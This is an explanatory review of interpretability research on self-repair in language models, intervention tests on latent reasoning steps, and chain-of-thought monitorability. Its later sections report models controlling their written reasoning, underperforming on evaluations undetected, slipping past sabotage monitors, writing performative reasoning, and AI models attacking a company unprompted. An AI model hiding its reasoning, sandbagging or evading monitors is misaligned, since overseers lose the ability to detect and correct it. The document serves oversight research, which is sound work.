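*The Hydra Effect* (2023) tested a Chinchilla language model with seven billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the most probable next token. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the later layers' contributions again. In their examples, a later attention layer added much more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the top token's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

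The name refers to the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the effect, but this model was trained without it. According to the paper, a small ablation effect does not mean a component is unimportant, and more important components may even be more robust to removal.

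Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a head made the correct token more probable.

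Part of the repair comes from normalization and requires no backup. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the remaining contents are divided by a smaller number and end up larger than they otherwise would. By a rough estimate, this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. On the tokens where one head mattered most, the enlargement occurred 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with its output from another input, and every time when it was replaced with zeros. The choice of replacement value can therefore affect how much repair researchers observe.

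Rushing and Nanda also traced repair to individual neurons that normally counteract a head. If a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The score falls by only 0.3x, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

### Backup or counterweight

In October 2026, researchers proposed that this last mechanism explains self-repair more generally. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that an ablation is one point on a scale and that researchers need several points to see what a later component is doing. Their models judged statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the judgement, and changed the signal in them by degrees. They set it to its normal strength (λ = 1), to zero (λ = 0), to the value from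 the opposite statement (λ = −1), and to points in between. They then measured how much each later component supported the original judgement:

contribution = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 0 and γ is −2, it lowers the score by 2 in the normal run, by 1 when the signal is halved, and not at all when the signal is zero. The contribution of a backup that switches on would instead stay flat until the signal was weak enough, then rise.

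Across four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the effects at two others fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the compensation is present before any ablation and that removing the signal only releases it. The result covers one kind of task and components chosen because they write words related to truth. They also note that their test doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Still, the result makes a dormant backup a less convincing explanation, and the test gives researchers a way to check for one.

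*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in adjacent layers. In five of seven model families, layers often partly reverse what the previous layer has just added, even without any ablation. When the researchers removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer tended to add something in the same direction instead. The reversal occurred in the Llama 3 family but not in GPT-2, so these two common base models for Coconut and CODI may compensate differently.

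### What is known about latent steps

In latent reasoning, only some of these mechanisms have direct evidence. Copies are the best established. In Liang and Pan's small CODI model, any one of several thoughts was nearly enough to produce the answer when the model could attend to no other. There is also evidence that steps contribute jointly, since restoring all of Coconut's thoughts recovered more arithmetic performance than restoring any one.

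Wang and Reid found direct evidence of recovery after an edit in looped models, where later loops rebuilt an answer that they had changed. But each loop may rebuild the content in every run, in which case the edit only reveals what the later loops normally do and doesn't activate a backup.

Self-repair between continuous thoughts is still an inference, since no published experiment appears to show that a later thought contributes more because an earlier one is missing. Li and colleagues zeroed one step at a time and compared the answers, but did not compare the contributions of the remaining steps. Coconut and CODI run on ordinary transformer layers, so similar compensation is plausible, but it could take a different form. For instance, replacing a whole continuous thought with zeros leaves nothing of that input for normalization to enlarge.

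A direct test would measure the effect of removing step 4 both in a normal run and with step 2 already missing. The difference between the two effects is the interaction between steps 2 and 4. If step 4 matters more without step 2, holding step 4 at its original value would then show whether it already held a copy of step 2's information before step 2 was removed.

Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each thought vector from the ones before it. On graph-hopping, in the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, no fitted formula did meaningfully better than assuming that a thought equals the previous one. Zeroing one thought therefore leaves near-copies on either side, and a single-step test could hardly detect what it contributes. However, accuracy on this task also held up when every thought was removed, so the models did not need these thoughts even collectively. On arithmetic, assuming that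 thoughts repeat did not work for either model, so their thoughts are not simply duplicates, though two different vectors can still encode the same number.

*Latent Thoughts Tuning* compares thoughts across problems instead. In a Coconut model built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the thoughts for different problems became nearly identical after two steps. If these later thoughts really are the same for every problem, they cannot carry information specific to any one problem. But the comparison relies on a plot that shows only the directions in which the vectors vary most, so it can miss small differences that affect the answer.

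### A rival answer that the output does not show

A test can also miss a step's effect because it records only the winning answer. Li and colleagues studied this with StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal would. They sampled several answers to each question and kept the questions on which the model sometimes said yes and sometimes no. At each latent step, they then estimated the probabilities of the two answers, p_Y and p_N, and took the smaller one as a superposition score:

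SS(t) = min(p_Y(t), p_N(t))

The score is 0.5 when the answers are equally probable and close to zero when one dominates. Li and colleagues estimated the probabilities in two ways. They scored "yes" and "no" as the model's next words at that point in the reasoning, and separately used a probe to read the answers from the latent state.

The first method gave a low score at every step, as though the model's answer were fixed almost immediately. The second gave much higher scores until the final step, where they dropped. It also gave CODI higher scores than Coconut. Li and colleagues conclude that the output can favor one answer early while the latent states still contain support for the other.

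The probe scores could also be high because the probe found no information about the answer, since it would then give each option a probability of about 0.5. The score therefore cannot distinguish support for both answers from support for neither. The paper describes the probe both as a fixed procedure for reading next-word probabilities and as a classifier trained on the latent states. The score's ambiguity matters most if the probe is a trained classifier, because its uncertainty might reveal little about the model.

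It is also unclear how the thoughts could differ between samples. Sampling changes the written words, which Coconut and CODI produce after the thoughts. Unless the researchers added another source of randomness, every sample for a question would have the same thoughts, whichever answer the model then wrote.

If the rival answer really is present, ablating a step can have an important effect without flipping the answer. Suppose the score for yes is 3 and the score for no is 2, and one latent step supplied 1.5 of the points for no. Removing that step leaves yes ahead by 3 to 0.5. The flip rate is zero, yet the step was the main reason the scores were close. An edit to a second step that lowers the score for yes by 2 would have changed the answer before the removal, but no longer does afterwards. The two steps therefore interact, even though the first appears to do nothing when tested alone.

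Recording the scores of both answers before and after each edit would reveal such effects. Li and colleagues did not combine the probe with an intervention, so it is also unknown whether the rival support they decoded influences anything. Removing the probe's direction from the latent state and measuring the effect on both answers would test that.

### Removing several steps and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to remove steps in groups. The number of edited runs grows quickly:

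| Test | Six continuous thoughts | Sixteen iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Every step alone | 6 | 16 |
| Every pair | 15 | 120 |
| Every non-empty subset | 63 | 65,535 |
| Every non-empty subset, with the prompt as one more part | 127 | 131,071 |

These counts are runs per problem for one replacement value. Testing all 63 subsets on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems would take 83,097 runs, which is manageable for a small model that answers in a few tokens. Testing all subsets of sixteen iterations would take about 86 million runs.

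Testing every combination of iterations would often be pointless. When researchers skip whole passes, only the number skipped matters, so there are sixteen different outcomes. Zeroing the whole state after two iterations gives the same result as zeroing it only after the later one, because the second edit erases everything the first one changed. Group tests on loops are useful only when each edit leaves part of the state unchanged, for example by editing one position or a few directions.

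Testing pairs of steps is a reasonable start for continuous thoughts, but it would show no effect in the earlier example, where the answer changes only after three steps are removed. Researchers can first remove all the steps, then each half of the sequence, and test smaller groups only where the answer changes. This takes fewer runs but can miss edits that do damage individually but not in combination, as happened with the resets at position 32.

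Removing several steps together also makes the model's state more abnormal, so the combined effect can exceed the sum of the single effects because the model breaks down. Replacing the steps with states from the same donor problem at least keeps those states consistent with one another. A norm-matched random control would show how much of the interaction is due to the size of the edits.

Subspace interventions can remove related information from every step in one run. They need fewer edited runs than testing all subsets of steps, but researchers first have to find the directions to remove, which takes a gradient computation for each problem in the method Aswal and colleagues used. The directions may also change from step to step. Aswal and colleagues found that the sensitive directions of adjacent thoughts overlapped heavily for Coconut and CODI on graph-hopping but less on arithmetic, where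 CODI's directions rotated strongly. Removing the same direction at every step could therefore leave a copy of the information untouched, so each step needs its own set of directions. Researchers may also remove too few directions. Ouro recovered when one direction was removed in its second loop but not when ten were removed.

When the redundant copy is in the prompt, removing any combination of latent steps may not change the answer. Researchers then need to corrupt the prompt as well and compare four conditions: both intact, only the latent steps removed, only the prompt corrupted, and both changed. The same interaction formula applies, with the prompt in place of one step. If the answer changes only when both are changed, the latent steps and the prompt are each enough to produce it. If corrupting the prompt alone changes the answer, researchers cannot tell from this experiment whether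 the latent steps also contributed. A milder corruption, such as averaging only one number out of the prompt, is less likely to change the answer by itself.

Researchers can also look for minimal sufficient sets. Such a set preserves the answer when they replace every step outside it, and none of its members can be left out. A problem can have several of these sets. If steps A and B are copies, the sets are {A} and {B}, but if both steps are indispensable, the only set is {A, B}. Listing the sets therefore distinguishes these two cases, which Shapley values do not.

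Researchers can find one minimal set with one run per step. They start with every step intact, replace one at a time, and keep each replacement that leaves the answer unchanged. The set they find depends on the order in which they try the steps. Finding every minimal set can require testing all the subsets, and there can be as many as 20 minimal sets with six steps and 12,870 with sixteen.

The quick search is also reliable only if keeping an extra step never makes the result worse, which isn't always true of latent reasoning. CODI, for example, solved 72 arithmetic problems only when its thoughts were missing. On such problems, a larger group of steps can fail where a smaller one succeeds, and the search may stop before it reaches the smaller one.

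## Whether intervention tests can replace checking written reasoning

Intervention tests can show which latent steps an answer depends on, but even a complete list of those steps would not show whether they are correct. People who check written reasoning judge whether each step is true and follows from the steps before it. A trained verifier, a second model that scores the steps, automates this check. A step can therefore pass an intervention test and fail a check of its correctness, or the reverse. Neither people nor verifiers need access to the weights or hidden states of the model being checked.

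### One wrong sum

Suppose a shop sells 27 red pens and 38 blue pens at $2 each, and a model has to calculate the total revenue. The shop sells 65 pens, so the correct answer is $130. After the model writes down the sum of 65, researchers change it to 75 and let the model continue from there.

| Sum the model writes | Its answer | Its answer after the change to 75 | Is the step true? | Does the answer depend on it? |
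|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 110 | 150 | No | Yes |
| 65 | 130 | 130 | Yes | No |
| 65 | 130 | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| 55 | 130 | 130 | No | No |

In the first row, the step determines the answer but is wrong. Anyone who adds 27 and 38 will find the error, but the intervention does not detect it, because 150 is what the algorithm "add, then double" gives for a sum of 75. The edit overwrites the result of the addition, so it tests only what the model does afterwards.

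In the second row, the step is valid but the model does not use it, perhaps because it computed the answer while processing the question. A reader would approve this solution even though the written sum had no effect on the answer.

The same problem arises with latent steps. If a continuous thought held 55 instead of 65, a value swap like those in CODI could still produce the predicted answer every time. Changing a number in the prompt, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did, comes closer to checking the addition. If the 27 becomes 28, the decoded sum should be 66, so a 56 would reveal the mistake, but only to researchers who know the right sum.

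A third kind of test looks for bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious or harmful behavior. A monitor may need to flag reasoning in which every step is valid, because an agent can reason correctly towards a harmful goal.

### The case for trusting interventions over text

Written reasoning can misreport what the model did, in which case a reader who checks it is checking the wrong calculation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such misreporting in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They tried to predict each model's final answer from unfinished reasoning in three ways:

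- They trained a probe on the model's hidden states up to that point.
- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer.
- They gave the text so far to another language model, which had to name the answer the text had reached or say that it had not reached one.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, but the other language model could not find the answer in the text until much later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding.

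They also measured how quickly each method became more accurate as the text grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope between the probe and the reader was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227. At least for DeepSeek-R1, then, the rate at which the reader improved using the text was much closer to the rate at which the probe improved using the hidden states when the questions were hard.

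These results support looking inside the model, but they don't show that interventions are the better evidence. The probe decodes an answer without testing whether the model uses it, and forcing an answer is a form of truncation, with the weaknesses described earlier. The text was also informative, since backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large change in the model's expected answer.

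A stronger argument for interventions is that they act on the computation. If a model still answers 130 after researchers change the sum in its written reasoning, they know it did not need that sum. But they still don't know how the model reached 130. Showing that a written explanation is false doesn't reveal the true one, and a latent step has no written explanation.

### Causal influence as a minimum requirement

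Aswal and colleagues are more cautious, calling influence on behavior a "necessary-but-not-sufficient" signal of mechanism. An explanation of what a latent step does should be rejected if the step doesn't affect behavior, but an effect doesn't prove the explanation.

Bhatia and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, the decoding method that Wang and Reid adapted to looped models. The decoded words suggested that a model was following a particular strategy, but interventions on the corresponding directions did not support this. A monitor that relied on the decoded words would have reported reasoning that the model was not using. Aswal and colleagues call this risk false interpretability and argue that it could lead people to watch the wrong features while harmful computation goes unnoticed.

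The second half rests on problems described in earlier sections, since an edit can disrupt the model or produce a result that fits several algorithms. Aswal and colleagues add that training a model to depend more on its thoughts would not show that those thoughts carry out faithful reasoning. In the pens example, such training could make the 55 determine the answer when the model had previously ignored it.

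The requirement is too strict for single steps, because other states can hold copies of the same information. It is more defensible for a group of states that includes all the copies.

Even then, the standard is for explaining a model, which is different from supervising one. Researchers could establish exactly how a model adds two numbers and find that its method gives wrong answers. Aswal and colleagues recommend combining causal tests with adversarial evaluation and oversight by people who know the subject.

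### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Other researchers, who swapped values in CODI on templated word problems, strongly favor keeping written, readable reasoning. They also think people should test interpretability tools on latent reasoners now, in case such models become standard.

The researchers' success with CODI may not carry over to models trained differently. They warn that a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the written examples used to train CODI, could develop much stranger representations.

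Korbak and colleagues give the main argument for keeping reasoning in text. In an ordinary transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and can return to the lower layers only when the model outputs a token and receives it as input. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Because the model was trained on human writing, people can usually understand that text.

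This argument applies only to tasks too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it could lose that habit or learn to hide its reasons. Korbak and colleagues also accept that, even on a hard task, the model might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning.

Looping weakens the argument, and limiting the number of passes per token doesn't always restore it. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but saves memory by storing keys and values for only five, so that the sixth pass overwrites the first. The first pass on the next token can then read what the sixth pass produced on the current one. The model can build on that result through the next token's sixth pass, whose output is available to the token after that. Each token adds about five passes to the chain, so 1,000 tokens could produce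 a chain of about 5,000 passes, even if the tokens were meaningless filler. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that sharing Huginn's cache in this way makes the computation deeper than the number of passes.

One way to track this risk is to measure opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation that never passes through something readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has worked on a definition based on which parts of the computation get their meaning from natural language. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report this depth for their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and let outsiders verify it. It also suggests measuring how well models perform without written reasoning, since depth measures only what an architecture permits.

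Keeping text readable has drawbacks, and step-by-step checking can make the text less trustworthy. In process supervision, developers reward a model for its reasoning steps as well as its final answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this may improve the reasoning but also make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. If a model is rewarded for writing "27 + 38 = 65", training encourages it to write that line whether or not it uses the 65. They therefore don't recommend that developers always preserve written reasoning in its present form.

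### Whether a deployed model already reasons this way

The closest known case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the model. *The Information* reported this first. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected to the coverage and said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

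*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki saying the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The post's author guesses from this that Astra makes three or four loops. Pachocki doesn't specify in that statement whether he measured depth for one token or a whole response, which matters if the model shares its cache between passes.

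Astra also writes a chain of thought, so it is at most a hybrid. A model that loops while preparing each written token can still produce readable reasoning, so Kahn is wrong to describe looped models in general as producing no readable text except the final answer. The machine-learning writer Raschka explains that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, as extra layers would, but does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. Looping more might reduce how much a model needs to write, as might making the model larger.

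The evidence for latent steps in a widely deployed model consists of press reports and brief public statements. Pachocki promised to release more details of the architecture later. These accounts don't show that Astra completes a multi-step argument within its loops. Without access to its weights and hidden states, outside researchers can't run the interventions that would test this.

Many of the critics worry less about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the dispute co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability.

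How far looping will spread is uncertain. Larger published models have not used more loops. Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two, fewer than Huginn or Ouro. But *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can complete tasks twice as long without writing its reasoning. Its author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects loops to help less than new layers. If the estimate is even roughly right, a modest increase in depth could matter.

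### How reliable written reasoning is now

Written reasoning still helps people supervise models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct the incident.

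Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed three kinds of test for measuring how much a reader can learn from the text:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer. These tests change the input and leave the hidden states alone.
- In process tests, the task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
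- In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

Their score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies these tests to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that could read the written reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote at length.

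In some tests, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions, and this shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. A reader could have found every step medically sound without realizing that the patient's opinion had influenced the answer.

OpenAI also tested whether models could control their written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When researchers asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about something else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

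OpenAI had earlier found that in other models, this control decreased with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. Astra's result suggests that developers can't count on those trends to keep newer models from controlling what they write. But obeying an instruction about style is easier than secretly planning something harmful, so the test can serve as an early warning but doesn't measure deception.

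The closest evidence on deception comes from tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and sometimes got past monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and the finding that DeepSeek-R1's text matches its hidden states better on harder questions.

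These studies measure whether a reader can infer what a model did, not whether the reader can find its mistakes. A monitor could score perfectly on a chain full of wrong sums if the chain accurately showed how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores that take less compute, in which a language model reads the text and rates how legible it is and how much of the reasoning it covers. These scores can't show whether a model ignored a clear and complete explanation.

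### What each method needs and what it covers

| | Checking written reasoning | Intervening on latent steps | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The text | Weights, hidden states and a replacement value, plus a hypothesis to test what a step contains | Argument from how the methods work |
| Cost per problem | One reading, or several for a careful check | Six edited runs to zero six thoughts separately, and 63 for every combination | Arithmetic |
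| Use during live operation | OpenAI monitors Astra this way | No example in the studies discussed here | Company report for text |
| Steps nobody thought to test | Visible if the model wrote them | Editing every step can reveal dependence, but not unexpected content | Argument, with experiments showing gaps in both |
| False steps | Visible to a competent reader | Not visible without decoding and a correct reference | Argument |
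| Harmful intent | Detectable in tests, with misses | Not yet tested by intervening on continuous thoughts | Experiments for text only |

Reading written reasoning can take considerable computing power, as OpenAI says of its monitoring of Astra, which covers every external use that involves tools. But the computation needed for interventions grows with the number of steps and replacement values. Causal tests of written reasoning are also demanding. Boppana and colleagues note that repeatedly generating text from different points can take too much computation for very large models or long chains.

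Interventions are also harder to use on a live agent than reading its written reasoning, which doesn't require a second run. To see how an edit changes the agent's behavior, researchers have to let the edited agent continue. If its next action is to delete a file or send a payment, they need a copy of its environment in which that action does no harm.

Decoding hidden states while a model is running is easier than intervening on them. Boppana and colleagues used their probe to stop reasoning once the answer was clear, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. This shows that monitors can use hidden states during normal operation, but the probe only reads those states and does not test what happens when they are changed.

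The two methods also miss different things. A reader can notice a written step that nobody expected, such as a plan to bypass a security check, but not a calculation that the model left out of the text. Researchers can zero each latent step in turn, without a hypothesis about what it contains, and find that the fourth one, for example, affects the answer. To learn that it contains such a plan, they must decode it or guess its content and test the guess.

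Harmful intent is especially hard to test by intervention because researchers can't predict a specific result, as they can with a sum. They could train a probe for deception and remove the direction it finds, but they would first need examples of deception. If the model's behavior then changed, they would still have to rule out general disruption as the cause. Researchers can read written statements such as "Let's hack", which Korbak and colleagues quote from real models, without this preparation.

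On present evidence, intervention tests can't replace step-by-step checking. They can show that a written or decoded step affects the answer, which a reader can't establish from the text alone, but someone still has to judge whether the step is right.

### Decoding a claim and testing its use

A combined check would do both jobs. For the pens problem, it would work as follows:

1. Decode the latent step into a claim, such as "27 + 38 = 55".
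2. Give the claim to a reader or verifier, who finds that the sum should be 65.
3. Replace the state with one that encodes 65 and see whether the answer changes from 110 to 130.

If the answer changes from 110, the researchers have found a mistake and shown that it affected the answer. If the answer stays at 110, the decoded claim may be wrong, or the model may be using another copy of the number.

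Parts of this procedure already exist. In the templated word problems, researchers decoded two intermediate values from CODI and confirmed by swapping states that the model used the second. They did not use the decoded values to look for errors, and their data suggest that doing so has limits. The correct intermediate values were highly probable even on problems that the model answered wrongly, so a verifier would have approved them and missed a mistake in the last operation, which the latent vectors did not show.

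Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked decoded solutions against changes in the prompt, but they did not edit the latent steps. None of these studies carried out all three stages on the same problems.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate hidden reasoning into text that people can monitor. The text could express more than a list of decoded numbers. However, the translator might learn to write a plausible solution from the question alone, without using the latent states. Its translation would then look correct even when the original model had made a mistake. Giving the translator the same question with latent states from a different problem would expose this failure, because the translation should change with the states.

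Korbak and colleagues suggest making a similar comparison for written reasoning by checking whether the words a monitor identifies as important also stand out in tests of the model's internals. They also propose studying hybrid models that keep some reasoning visible, which would give researchers written steps to compare with the decoded ones. Agreement between the two would not prove that the model used either.

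Decoding errors would limit any combined check. A decoder that recovers each step correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would recover all the steps of a five-step solution only 59% of the time. Researchers could check the steps separately, but each decoding error would still take up a verifier's time and could prompt an unnecessary intervention. The intervention stage also works best when a correction has a predictable result, so it is easier to apply to arithmetic than to advice or intentions.

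A direct test would plant known mistakes. Researchers could take problems that a latent reasoner solves correctly, replace the state for 65 with a state for 55 from another problem, and keep the cases in which the answer becomes 110. They would mix these with unedited runs and apply the combined check without using the locations of the mistakes. For comparison, readers would look for the same false sums in the written reasoning of a similar model. Comparing the share of mistakes found and the number of false alarms would show how close the combined check comes to ordinary reading. Researchers should also plant some mistakes in steps that don't affect the answer, to test whether the check distinguishes harmless errors from those that change the answer.
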